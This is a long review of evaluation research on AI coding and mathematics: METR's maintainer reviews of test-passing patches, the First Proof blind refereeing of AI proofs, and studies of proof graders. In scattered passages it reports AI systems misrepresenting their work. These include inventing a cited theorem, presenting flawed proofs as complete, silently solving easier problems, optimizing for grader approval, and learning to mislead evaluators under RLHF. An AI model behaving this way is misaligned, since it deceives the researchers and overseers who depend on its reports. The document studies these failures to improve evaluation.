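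The exact horizons are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and has few very short or very long tasks. METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to find some of the 50% points, and is confident only in the large difference in level.

### Is the gap growing?

The test scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. METR calls the evidence weak, and five models from a 15-month period were unlikely to provide much stronger evidence. If the trend were reliable, it would mean that benchmarks were becoming less informative as models improved, as one would expect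 if developers were selecting for passed tests.

The trend determines how long the gap will be a practical problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even twofold to tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. A sevenfold gap is about 2.8 doublings, so at those rates the maintainers' horizon would reach today's test horizon in 8 to 17 months.

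This calculation assumes that the horizon grows as fast under the maintainers' standard as under the tests, which the study couldn't establish. Even if it does, the test score will also have risen by then, so someone who reads the newest score as a measure of usefulness will overestimate usefulness by the same factor as before.

### What the study leaves open

Each model had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments, and many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more round of revision. METR also used a single harness and did little to steer the models towards each project's conventions. It thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems, and says it has not found a limit on what the models can do.

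The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old as of December 2026. Current models may well produce a larger share of mergeable patches. The study is better evidence about the tests than about the models, because hidden tests written for one human fix are a weak check on a different fix, whichever model writes it. But the share of passing patches that are mergeable also depends on how often a model writes mergeable patches, so METR's figure of one-half is not a reliable estimate for current systems.

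### Replacing SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The second reason seems to contradict METR, which found such a fault on only one issue in 27. The difference may arise because the two organisations examined different problems. An audit of problems that models keep failing will find more faulty tests than an audit of typical ones, and METR's small sample was not random. In any case, METR found that the tests pass bad patches, whereas OpenAI found that they fail good ones.

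Tests that are too narrow can make the highest scores the least trustworthy when systems have seen the original fixes in training. Suppose that for 10% of the problems the tests accept only code that resembles the original fix, perhaps because they require a function name that the issue never mentions. A system that solves every problem correctly in its own way will score about 90%, while one that remembers the original fixes can score higher. Gains above about 90% may therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

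Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, grades AI-written changes in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, the same question METR asked its reviewers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

METR's maintainers sent back about a third of the human patches they reviewed, so ordinary human work would also score well below 100% under an equally strict standard. The 49.1% score therefore does not mean half of human quality. It also cannot be compared with METR's results to measure progress since 2025, because the tasks are different.

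A benchmark designed to approximate the maintainer's decision is an improvement, but its grade is still a proxy, and developers can select models that score well on it. OpenAI included FrontierCode 2.0 among the benchmarks at the launch of its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at optimizing for what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is a good reason for anyone who uses a model grader in place of maintainers to keep checking its grades against maintainers' decisions on patches from the newest models.

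### A research task with a measurable goal

Fixing a known issue is only loosely like research. METR came closer with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The score is the training time, which is also what the contestants want to reduce, so the score is less likely to differ from the goal than it is with a set of tests.

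The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each run spend up to $10,000. METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer reviewed the ideas behind the AI results and estimated that about 70% could in principle go into the project. Many were not very original, though he praised one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5.

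The gains that vanished look like regressional error, because training times vary from run to run. Repeating the measurement corrects this error and takes only computing time. METR needed somebody who knew the project to tell whether an idea was unoriginal or awkward to integrate, which repeated measurements could not have shown. This was true even though the score measured the contest's goal almost perfectly.

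### METR's November 2026 update

METR's time horizons are all based on tasks whose answers a program can check. In November 2026, METR published results on a harder set of such tasks, along with results on tasks that experts have to judge.

Progress on the checkable tasks has been very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on coding and optimisation.

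METR needed new tasks because the old ones were no longer hard enough for current models. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who does know it would often be much quicker, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of a specialist's work. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences taken from METR's own paper, including automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Even artificial tasks can rank models, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing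 of substance. The criticism is stronger against reading the hours literally.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that a literal reading of horizon estimates can be far off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of only a few hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success and finds that METR-style estimates exceed OpenAI's internal task lengths by a factor of 33 and Google's by a factor of 41.

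Automatic scoring probably isn't the main cause of these differences. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR bases its times on, which could by itself explain the gap between 27 hours and a few hours. His larger factors also depend on a METR horizon that was estimated from a general index of AI capability, not measured. Unlike the patch reviews, these comparisons change the tasks, the people and the marking at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any one.

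### Tasks that only experts can mark

METR's judged tasks are closer to the parts of research that automatic tests omit. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Press accounts differ on whether the number was zero, so the exact count is less certain than the designs' general weakness.

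Designing an evaluation is a hard test because the model has to decide what is worth measuring, as a mathematician has to decide which question is worth asking. The result would be more informative with a human baseline. If METR's staff would also reject most evaluations that people propose, a low count for the models is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

One likely reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to appear. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. If so, progress on checkable tasks will overstate progress in research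 as a whole, even when every score is correct. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may be temporary.

Whether it is only a delay depends partly on how well language models can grade work. In its 2025 pilot, METR pointed out that if models could judge messy work reliably, developers could use those judgements as a training reward where no automatic test exists. In another task in the November update, METR had models score philosophical arguments, which have no answer key. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

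## Blind refereeing of AI proofs on unpublished problems

METR's maintainers reviewed fixes for known faults in code. First Proof, a project that university mathematicians set up, does something similar for research mathematics. Specialists referee AI-written proofs of results that a mathematician has already proved but not yet published, so a system can't look up the answer. The organisers ran three batches of ten problems in 2026, with stricter rules each time.

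### The first batch, February 2026

Abouzaid and ten colleagues put together the first batch of questions. Each came from the research of one of the eleven mathematicians, who already had a proof of about five pages or less. They published the questions in early February and the answers on 13 February. In between, anyone could try any AI system on the questions. The group set no marking scheme and wrote that the list should not count as a benchmark.

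The organisers also ran their own trials with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author commented on the best answers. Two were essentially correct. On question 10, about a numerical method for data arrays with missing entries, Tammy Kolda judged the best answer better than her own because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper that the answer had not cited.

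Several of the failed answers solved a different problem. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some answers chose a different function for each member, which makes the problem much easier and the solution well known, and not all of them mentioned the change. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution, and had ruled out the trivial solution of using that distribution to define the process. The best answers gave the trivial solution anyway. A very short sketch of the proof for Martin Hairer's question was on his homepage, so the question was not entirely unpublished. ChatGPT quoted the sketch and described it as a detailed proof.

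OpenAI published its own attempts on 14 February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company thought at least five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were very likely correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed those five and problem 2. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI produced the attempts over a week, with models still in training working alongside mathematicians who knew the relevant fields. Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

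Nobody could turn claims like these into a score. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet and had trouble telling how much of the work the AI had done by itself. A mathematician who tells a model that its fourth step looks wrong has helped it, even without supplying any mathematics, and a week of such remarks may help a great deal. The two essentially correct answers in the organisers' own trials are the firmest result of the first batch because the organisers knew exactly what they had asked, did not coax the models towards better answers, and had an expert on each question to read the results.

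### The second batch: how the test worked

For the second batch, the organisers founded a nonprofit, ran all the tests themselves and recruited referees. Nature described this batch as the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

Each contributor supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public, with a statement of how new the argument was and how long it had taken to find. An expert refereed each proof, and some contributors revised theirs in response. Gilbert, a participant, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate questions. The contributors tried them on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit and on terms under which the provider kept no data. They could not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance because it was not available on those terms. The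 organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained.

The tests ran from 28 May to 1 June on the organisers' cloud account. Each system had to be code that called publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once, had 24 hours without human input, and could write up to 12 pages on each problem. These conditions removed most of the February doubts about human help.

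Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days. The solutions carried random animal names in place of the systems' names, and two or three referees read each one, giving most weight to correctness. They chose among four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections concern style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
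| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | No |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | No |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field would repair the error. If the referee was confident enough in the repair that nobody would need to review it, the revision was minor. Otherwise it was major. This rule is useful for judging AI output because referees decide whether an expert would have to check the repair, which is less vague than judging how bad the error is.

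An editorial board combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict per solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all of the recommendations, about 100 in total. The referees agreed on pass or fail for 38 of the 39 solutions. They could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements were not fully independent, but agreement this close suggests that the line between pass and fail was clear to people in the field.

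### The second batch: results

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 had no clear fix. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem otherwise. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the best score as six or seven. Technical faults also corrupted the Momus run, so its single pass is poor evidence of what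 the system could do.

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did without a harness, but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil, which was also built mainly on that model, passed two problems that ChatGPT had failed.

The time people took to solve a problem was a bad predictor of whether AI would solve it. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, took Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months of serious effort. ChatGPT solved it for $11, and all three referees found the proof correct and complete. Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, took Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time. All four systems failed to solve it, including ProofCouncil, whose attempt cost $951.

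### What lay behind the verdicts

The passing solutions varied widely in quality, and ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 was one of the best. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an abrupt push whenever the temperature is zero can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different argument at a cost of $313 and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

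ProofCouncil's incomplete answer to problem 3 also passed. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p is 1 divided by a whole number and for another family of values that seems to be new, and it gave counterexamples for most values above one third. It missed a link to a well-known conjecture, which the contributors had used to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Nobody has a complete answer, and the contributors suspect that finding one may be as hard as proving the conjecture. The pass was fair, but someone who saw only the mark would assume that the question had been fully answered.

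On problem 2, about paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil's solution followed Richard Schwartz's published argument, in places line by line. It reused his terms and even his labels for points without citing his paper. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a person had submitted it. UCLA's solution cited two older papers but not Schwartz's, an omission one referee called "pretty shocking". Both solutions passed with minor revisions. At least 11 of the 17 passing solutions had missing or incorrect references.

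A failing solution could look better than a passing one. ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 stated a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, the author of the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. The invented statement was essentially what ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed, but a reader would need to know the paper or look it up to catch the error.

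ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was mostly clear. It covered the easy material at length, but gave the crucial step one vague paragraph that cited important works irrelevant to the claim. On problem 5, it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). ChatGPT had called this the key point, and the organisers remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to pinpoint.

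Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions often treated routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. The amount of detail in a proof is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. Spot checks are also less useful than usual, because most pages a reader might pick would be fine. Not all systems disclosed their failures. ProofCouncil made clear that its answer to problem 4 was partial, but ChatGPT presented its flawed proof for problem 5 as complete.

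### The third batch: separate marks and a penalty for wrong answers

The third batch, in October 2026, dealt with two of these weaknesses. Referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, so the marks could show copying even when a proof was correct. A wrong answer could receive a negative mark, while a system that submitted nothing received zero.

Under ordinary marking, a system loses nothing by guessing. The new correctness marks ran from −1 to 1. If every right answer earned 1 and every wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's score on average only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. The system would therefore need to estimate how reliable its own proofs were, and anyone using those proofs without a referee would also want it to be able to do this.

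First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. Jiang and colleagues give the correctness results from the full report, in which an answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Problems left unanswered | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 4 |
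| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |

Siege was the only system that withheld any answers. It held back half of them, and three of the five it submitted were correct. That is a slightly lower share than GPT-6 Astra achieved while answering everything, so there is no sign that Siege was especially good at telling its correct proofs from its incorrect ones. But it submitted only two incorrect answers, compared with three from GPT-6 Astra and six from MerLean, and someone who could not check the proofs might reasonably prefer that.

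A harness's score is a poor measure of the model inside it, because the harness can lower or raise the score. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and got fewer problems right than GPT-6 Astra did alone. ProofCouncil, which used the same model with several others in support, got more right than GPT-6 Astra alone.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. First Proof (2026) reports that the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. By that comparison, open-weight models trail the leading models in research mathematics by well over the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May. A mathematician who wants to keep unpublished work off a company's servers would have to accept a much weaker assistant.

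### The narrowing gap in correctness

The gap between AI proofs and correct proofs has narrowed very quickly. In February, two of the ten best answers from the organisers' trials were essentially correct. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems in a single attempt, and in October GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, and every problem in the October batch had a correct solution from at least one system. (First Proof puts ProofCouncil's improvement at two problems, which fits only if one credits it with the problem that it lost to server errors in June.)

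The batches had different problems and slightly different pass marks, so these numbers don't form an exact trend. However, the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from about five pages to eight and then twelve, which probably made the later batches harder. The cost of OpenAI's entry fell from $117 in June to $36 in October, or from about $23 to about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, so its two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

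Attribution has improved less. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. At least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct proofs therefore had inadequate citations, as did at least two of ProofCouncil's nine. Citation is one of the few things that a harness clearly improved, which suggests that making a model go back and look for its sources would fix part of the problem.

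Exposition remains weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for it. ProofCouncil's headline score of nine out of ten counts only correctness. Between three and seven of its answers could have been correct, properly cited and free of a negative score for exposition, depending on how the faults overlapped.

Referees in June had already criticized the writing. One called a correct proof for problem 6 "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and lacked motivation. Another wrote that ChatGPT's proof of the same result followed the human strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Such a proof shows that the statement is true, but a mathematician who wants to adapt it to a related problem has to work out again why it works.

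### Scores without referees

Anyone can rerun the problems now that they are public, but getting specialists to read the results is much harder. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on UCLA's June entry, ran a new harness called Ansatz on both later batches without web access. They report nine complete solutions in each. On the second batch, they also count a partial answer to problem 3 as a pass, which makes ten out of ten.

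These nines are not comparable to ProofCouncil's, because models rather than referees accepted the proofs, as Jiang and colleagues say. For the third batch, another model then compared the statements of the results, but not the proofs, with the published answers. When a problem has the form "prove that X", the question already contains the answer, so comparing statements cannot catch a proof like the one ChatGPT based on an invented theorem.

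The conditions were also easier. Ansatz solved eight problems of the second batch in its initial run. It solved Guth's problem 4 only after the team had lifted the time limit and forced a change of strategy. If that proof is correct, it is a considerable achievement, since no system had come close in June. The team also tried letting the agents approve their own work, and the agents rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh model then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, including part of the solution to one problem that the team had counted as solved.

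### How much the design can show

First Proof's protocol is one of the most careful for research mathematics. The referees didn't know which system had written each proof, and the organisers published the proofs, reports and logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the project unrestricted donations, but the blind grading and open records make it hard to see how the donations could have affected the scores.

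First Proof lacks a human baseline, like the human patches that METR mixed in with the AI ones. Its referees knew that every solution they reviewed came from an AI system, and the human proofs went through a separate review that allowed revisions. Referees sometimes compared a solution's exposition with that of a typical human paper, but from memory. Nobody knows how many human proofs would have received a negative mark for exposition or citation under the same rules.

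The problems are also easier than research in one respect, because everyone involved knew that each had an answer with a short proof. A mathematician at work often doesn't know whether a statement is true, or whether a proof would take ten pages or two hundred. Even so, two of the June rejections were for attempts to prove the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The problems are harder than research in another respect, because the organisers screened out those that followed quickly from published results. Everyday research contains plenty of such problems, and AI systems may do better on them than First Proof's scores suggest.

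Short proofs also limit how important the problems can be. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that many questions in the first batch were not important enough to publish separately. Most were lemmas, small steps in larger works whose main results were beyond the systems of the time. Working out which lemmas a larger work needs takes significant effort. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, so the batches are unlikely to grow much. Each score will therefore continue to rest on about ten problems and have a wide margin of error.

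The largest omission is still the choice of questions, as the organisers acknowledge. Problem 7 of the second batch shows how much of the work can go into posing a question. It asks whether a geometric object, built from the ways of pairing letters in a word, can always be shrunk to a point. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, wrote that the novelty lay in defining the object. Once he and his co-authors had the definition, they spent two or three hours trying to prove a property that turned out to be false, then found a counterexample immediately. All four AI systems also found a counterexample, including Momus, which passed no other problem, but they received the definition in the question.

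## Studies of how well people and models check long proofs

The solutions in First Proof's June batch were at most 12 pages long, and the referees agreed on pass or fail for all but one of them. Many research papers are much longer, and finding no errors in a long proof is weaker evidence that it is correct than finding none in a short one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proof contains an average of 0.05 serious errors a page and a checker catches 80% of them. Then 0.01 errors a page survive, and the chance that at least one survives in a proof of L pages is 1 − e^(−0.01L). The table gives this chance for other lengths and catch rates.

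| Share of errors caught | 10 pages | 50 pages | 200 pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 80% | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A text that is 20 times as long is equally safe only if the checker misses a twentieth as many errors.

The formula treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false assertion, every later step of an argument can be valid and the argument still unsound. If errors came in groups of four, and the checker either caught or missed all four together, the chance of an error surviving in 200 pages would drop from 86% to 39%, though each surviving group would do more damage.

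The formula also assumes constant attention and equally visible errors. The AI proofs in First Proof were thinnest at the hardest steps, where mistakes are probably both more common and harder to see. Differences in visibility matter most when a second reader checks the proof. If every error were equally visible, a second reader who also caught 80% would cut the chance that at least one error survives from 86% to 33%. If instead half the errors are in hard steps, and each reader catches 95% of the easy errors and 65% of the hard ones, each still catches 80% on average, but the chance after two readings is 46%.

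Long proofs pose an extra problem for AI checkers because a model's performance tends to fall as its input grows. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on short and long texts. After eight runs, the model had found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of AI solutions to recent olympiad problems. It found only about 60% of the known errors in 100 research papers.

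The papers were harder as well as longer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. *Hard2Verify* also counts every step that follows from a mistake as wrong, so a checker that finds the original mistake can easily find several more wrong steps. The 60% figure is probably the better guide to research.

### Bad proofs passed and good proofs failed

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of model graders with experts. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts and seven model graders marked the proofs, and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

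| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share of bad proofs passed | Share of good proofs failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of error offset each other. It passed two in five of the bad proofs and failed one in eight of the good ones, which a comparison of pass rates alone would not show.

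GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader, and about 83% of the proofs it passed were good. That figure depends on the share of all the proofs that were good, which was two thirds. If only 5% were good, as may happen with open problems, the same error rates would mean that about 11% of the proofs it passed were good.

The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 points too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 points too low, probably because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that experts were happy to leave out. More detailed instructions didn't help. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' under a general marking guide and 0.67 under a more specific one.

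In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes worth a chosen number of points in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

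The kappa for agreement between two experts was 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached 0.53. New research results have no reference solution, so 0.53 is the more relevant figure for them.

When decided by majority vote over 16 attempts, Kimi K2.5's marks were about two points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were about half a point too low.

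Averaging several graders' scores can make the graders look more accurate than they are. *MathNet* (2026) had four models mark answers to 35 olympiad-level problems. The models gave Claude Opus 4.5's answers scores ranging from 31% to 72%, with an average of 46.0%, close to the human experts' 46.8%. For GPT-5's answers, the models' average was 87.1% but the experts' score was 76.8%, so the close match for Claude may have been luck.

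Earlier studies had found that models overrate proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues cite several from 2025, including the *Open Proof Corpus*, in which people marked AI proofs of competition problems. Models that solve problems well can still be poor at grading proofs. According to Barkallah and colleagues, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs.

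### Grading proofs at research level

Newer models have been better at finding errors in research proofs, but they still miss many. Barkallah and colleagues used the referee reports from First Proof's June batch to build a test of 16 proofs. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole and found 54% of the errors. About three quarters of its objections matched something a referee had found.

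The test includes only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it leaves out the most contested cases. It also has only three correct proofs, which is far too few to measure how often a grader marks a correct proof as wrong.

Failing good work matters a great deal when good proofs are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on the share of good proofs that a grader may reject, then measure how many bad ones it catches. Let p be the share of proofs that are good, c the share of bad proofs caught, and f the share of good proofs rejected. For each good proof found, an expert has to read on average

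1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f)) proofs.

This example assumes that 5% of the proofs are good (p = 5%) and that the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones (f = 5%). Without a grader, the expert reads 20 proofs for each good one. On First Proof problems, a vote over 16 judgements by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, caught 35.9% of the bad proofs, which would reduce the expert's reading to about 14 proofs for each good one. A method that searches for errors and then checks each one separately caught 58.0%, or 62.3% after extra training. Either rate would reduce the number to about 9.

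This saves the expert more than half the work, but nearly eight of those nine proofs are still bad. Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, which inflates the results. But they chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the grader to solve.

### Graders that share a model with the author

A model that checks its own proofs might favour them, or it might repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. The evidence for favouritism is mixed. After adjusting for the quality of each proof and each grader's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders changed the scores of proofs from their own model family by only −0.014 to +0.033 points.

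In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every grader ranked its own answers higher than outside graders ranked them. Revealing which model had written each answer weakened the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce this bias.

A model's favouritism towards its own answers is hard to measure, because a model that gets a problem wrong will often misjudge other answers to it too, which can look like a preference for its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a corrected measurement on a set of mathematics problems reduced the apparent self-preference of Llama 3.3 70B from 29.4% to 4.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 46.6% to 18.9%, which is still substantial.

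For proofs, the larger problem is probably that reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes. A recent paper proved the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open in number theory for more than 50 years. Human readers missed a mistake in an earlier version, and so did 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. Nie and colleagues found it with their own checking system, which shows that a different procedure can catch what many repetitions of the usual one have missed.

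A model can catch some of its own errors if it checks its work afresh. Aletheia uses the same base model to write proofs and to check them. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that a separate checking step lets the model recognise flaws it overlooked while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Checking afresh removes that support but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacked.

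### How reliable human checkers are

All these studies use human experts as the standard, but experts also disagree with each other. The two experts who marked Ospanov and colleagues' planted errors gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other on 85%. Pass-or-fail marking is more consistent, and the same paper cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% for mathematics competitions.

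If two graders make independent mistakes and agree 90.4% of the time, each is wrong on about 5% of proofs. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true error rate is higher. Agreement between graders is therefore only an indirect measure of accuracy.

Errors also remain in papers that people have written and checked. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had posted a corrected version and named the faulty lemma or theorem. Most such corrections are probably minor, but one author wrote that the error affected the main result and that nobody knew whether that result was true.

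Nie and colleagues checked 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. They found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. The team also found errors in papers published in leading journals.

Neither collection gives an error rate for mathematics as a whole, because one consists entirely of papers with known errors and the other of AI work on famous problems. But the 11 preprints show that a paper can contain an error even if its main theorem is correct. The length model gives the chance that some error survives, which may be much higher than the chance that the main theorem is wrong.

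Careful checking takes a lot of time. The experts in *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours checking university-level proofs, about 45 minutes each. Refereeing at First Proof's June meeting took about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs were so clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that one of the main findings was how difficult the proofs were to check.

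### Convincing output that is wrong

If developers reward a model for approval, it may learn to be convincing instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this in question answering and programming. Models trained with an imperfect proxy for human judgement as the reward learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong.

The team then rewarded the models only for answers that were actually correct. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Rewarding correctness alone therefore avoided much of the deception but didn't produce work that people could easily check.

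Models also produce convincing but wrong proofs when asked to prove false statements. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of theorems altered to make them false. The strongest model tested "proved" about 29% of them. Someone who relied on a model of that period to test a conjecture could therefore get a confident proof of a false statement.

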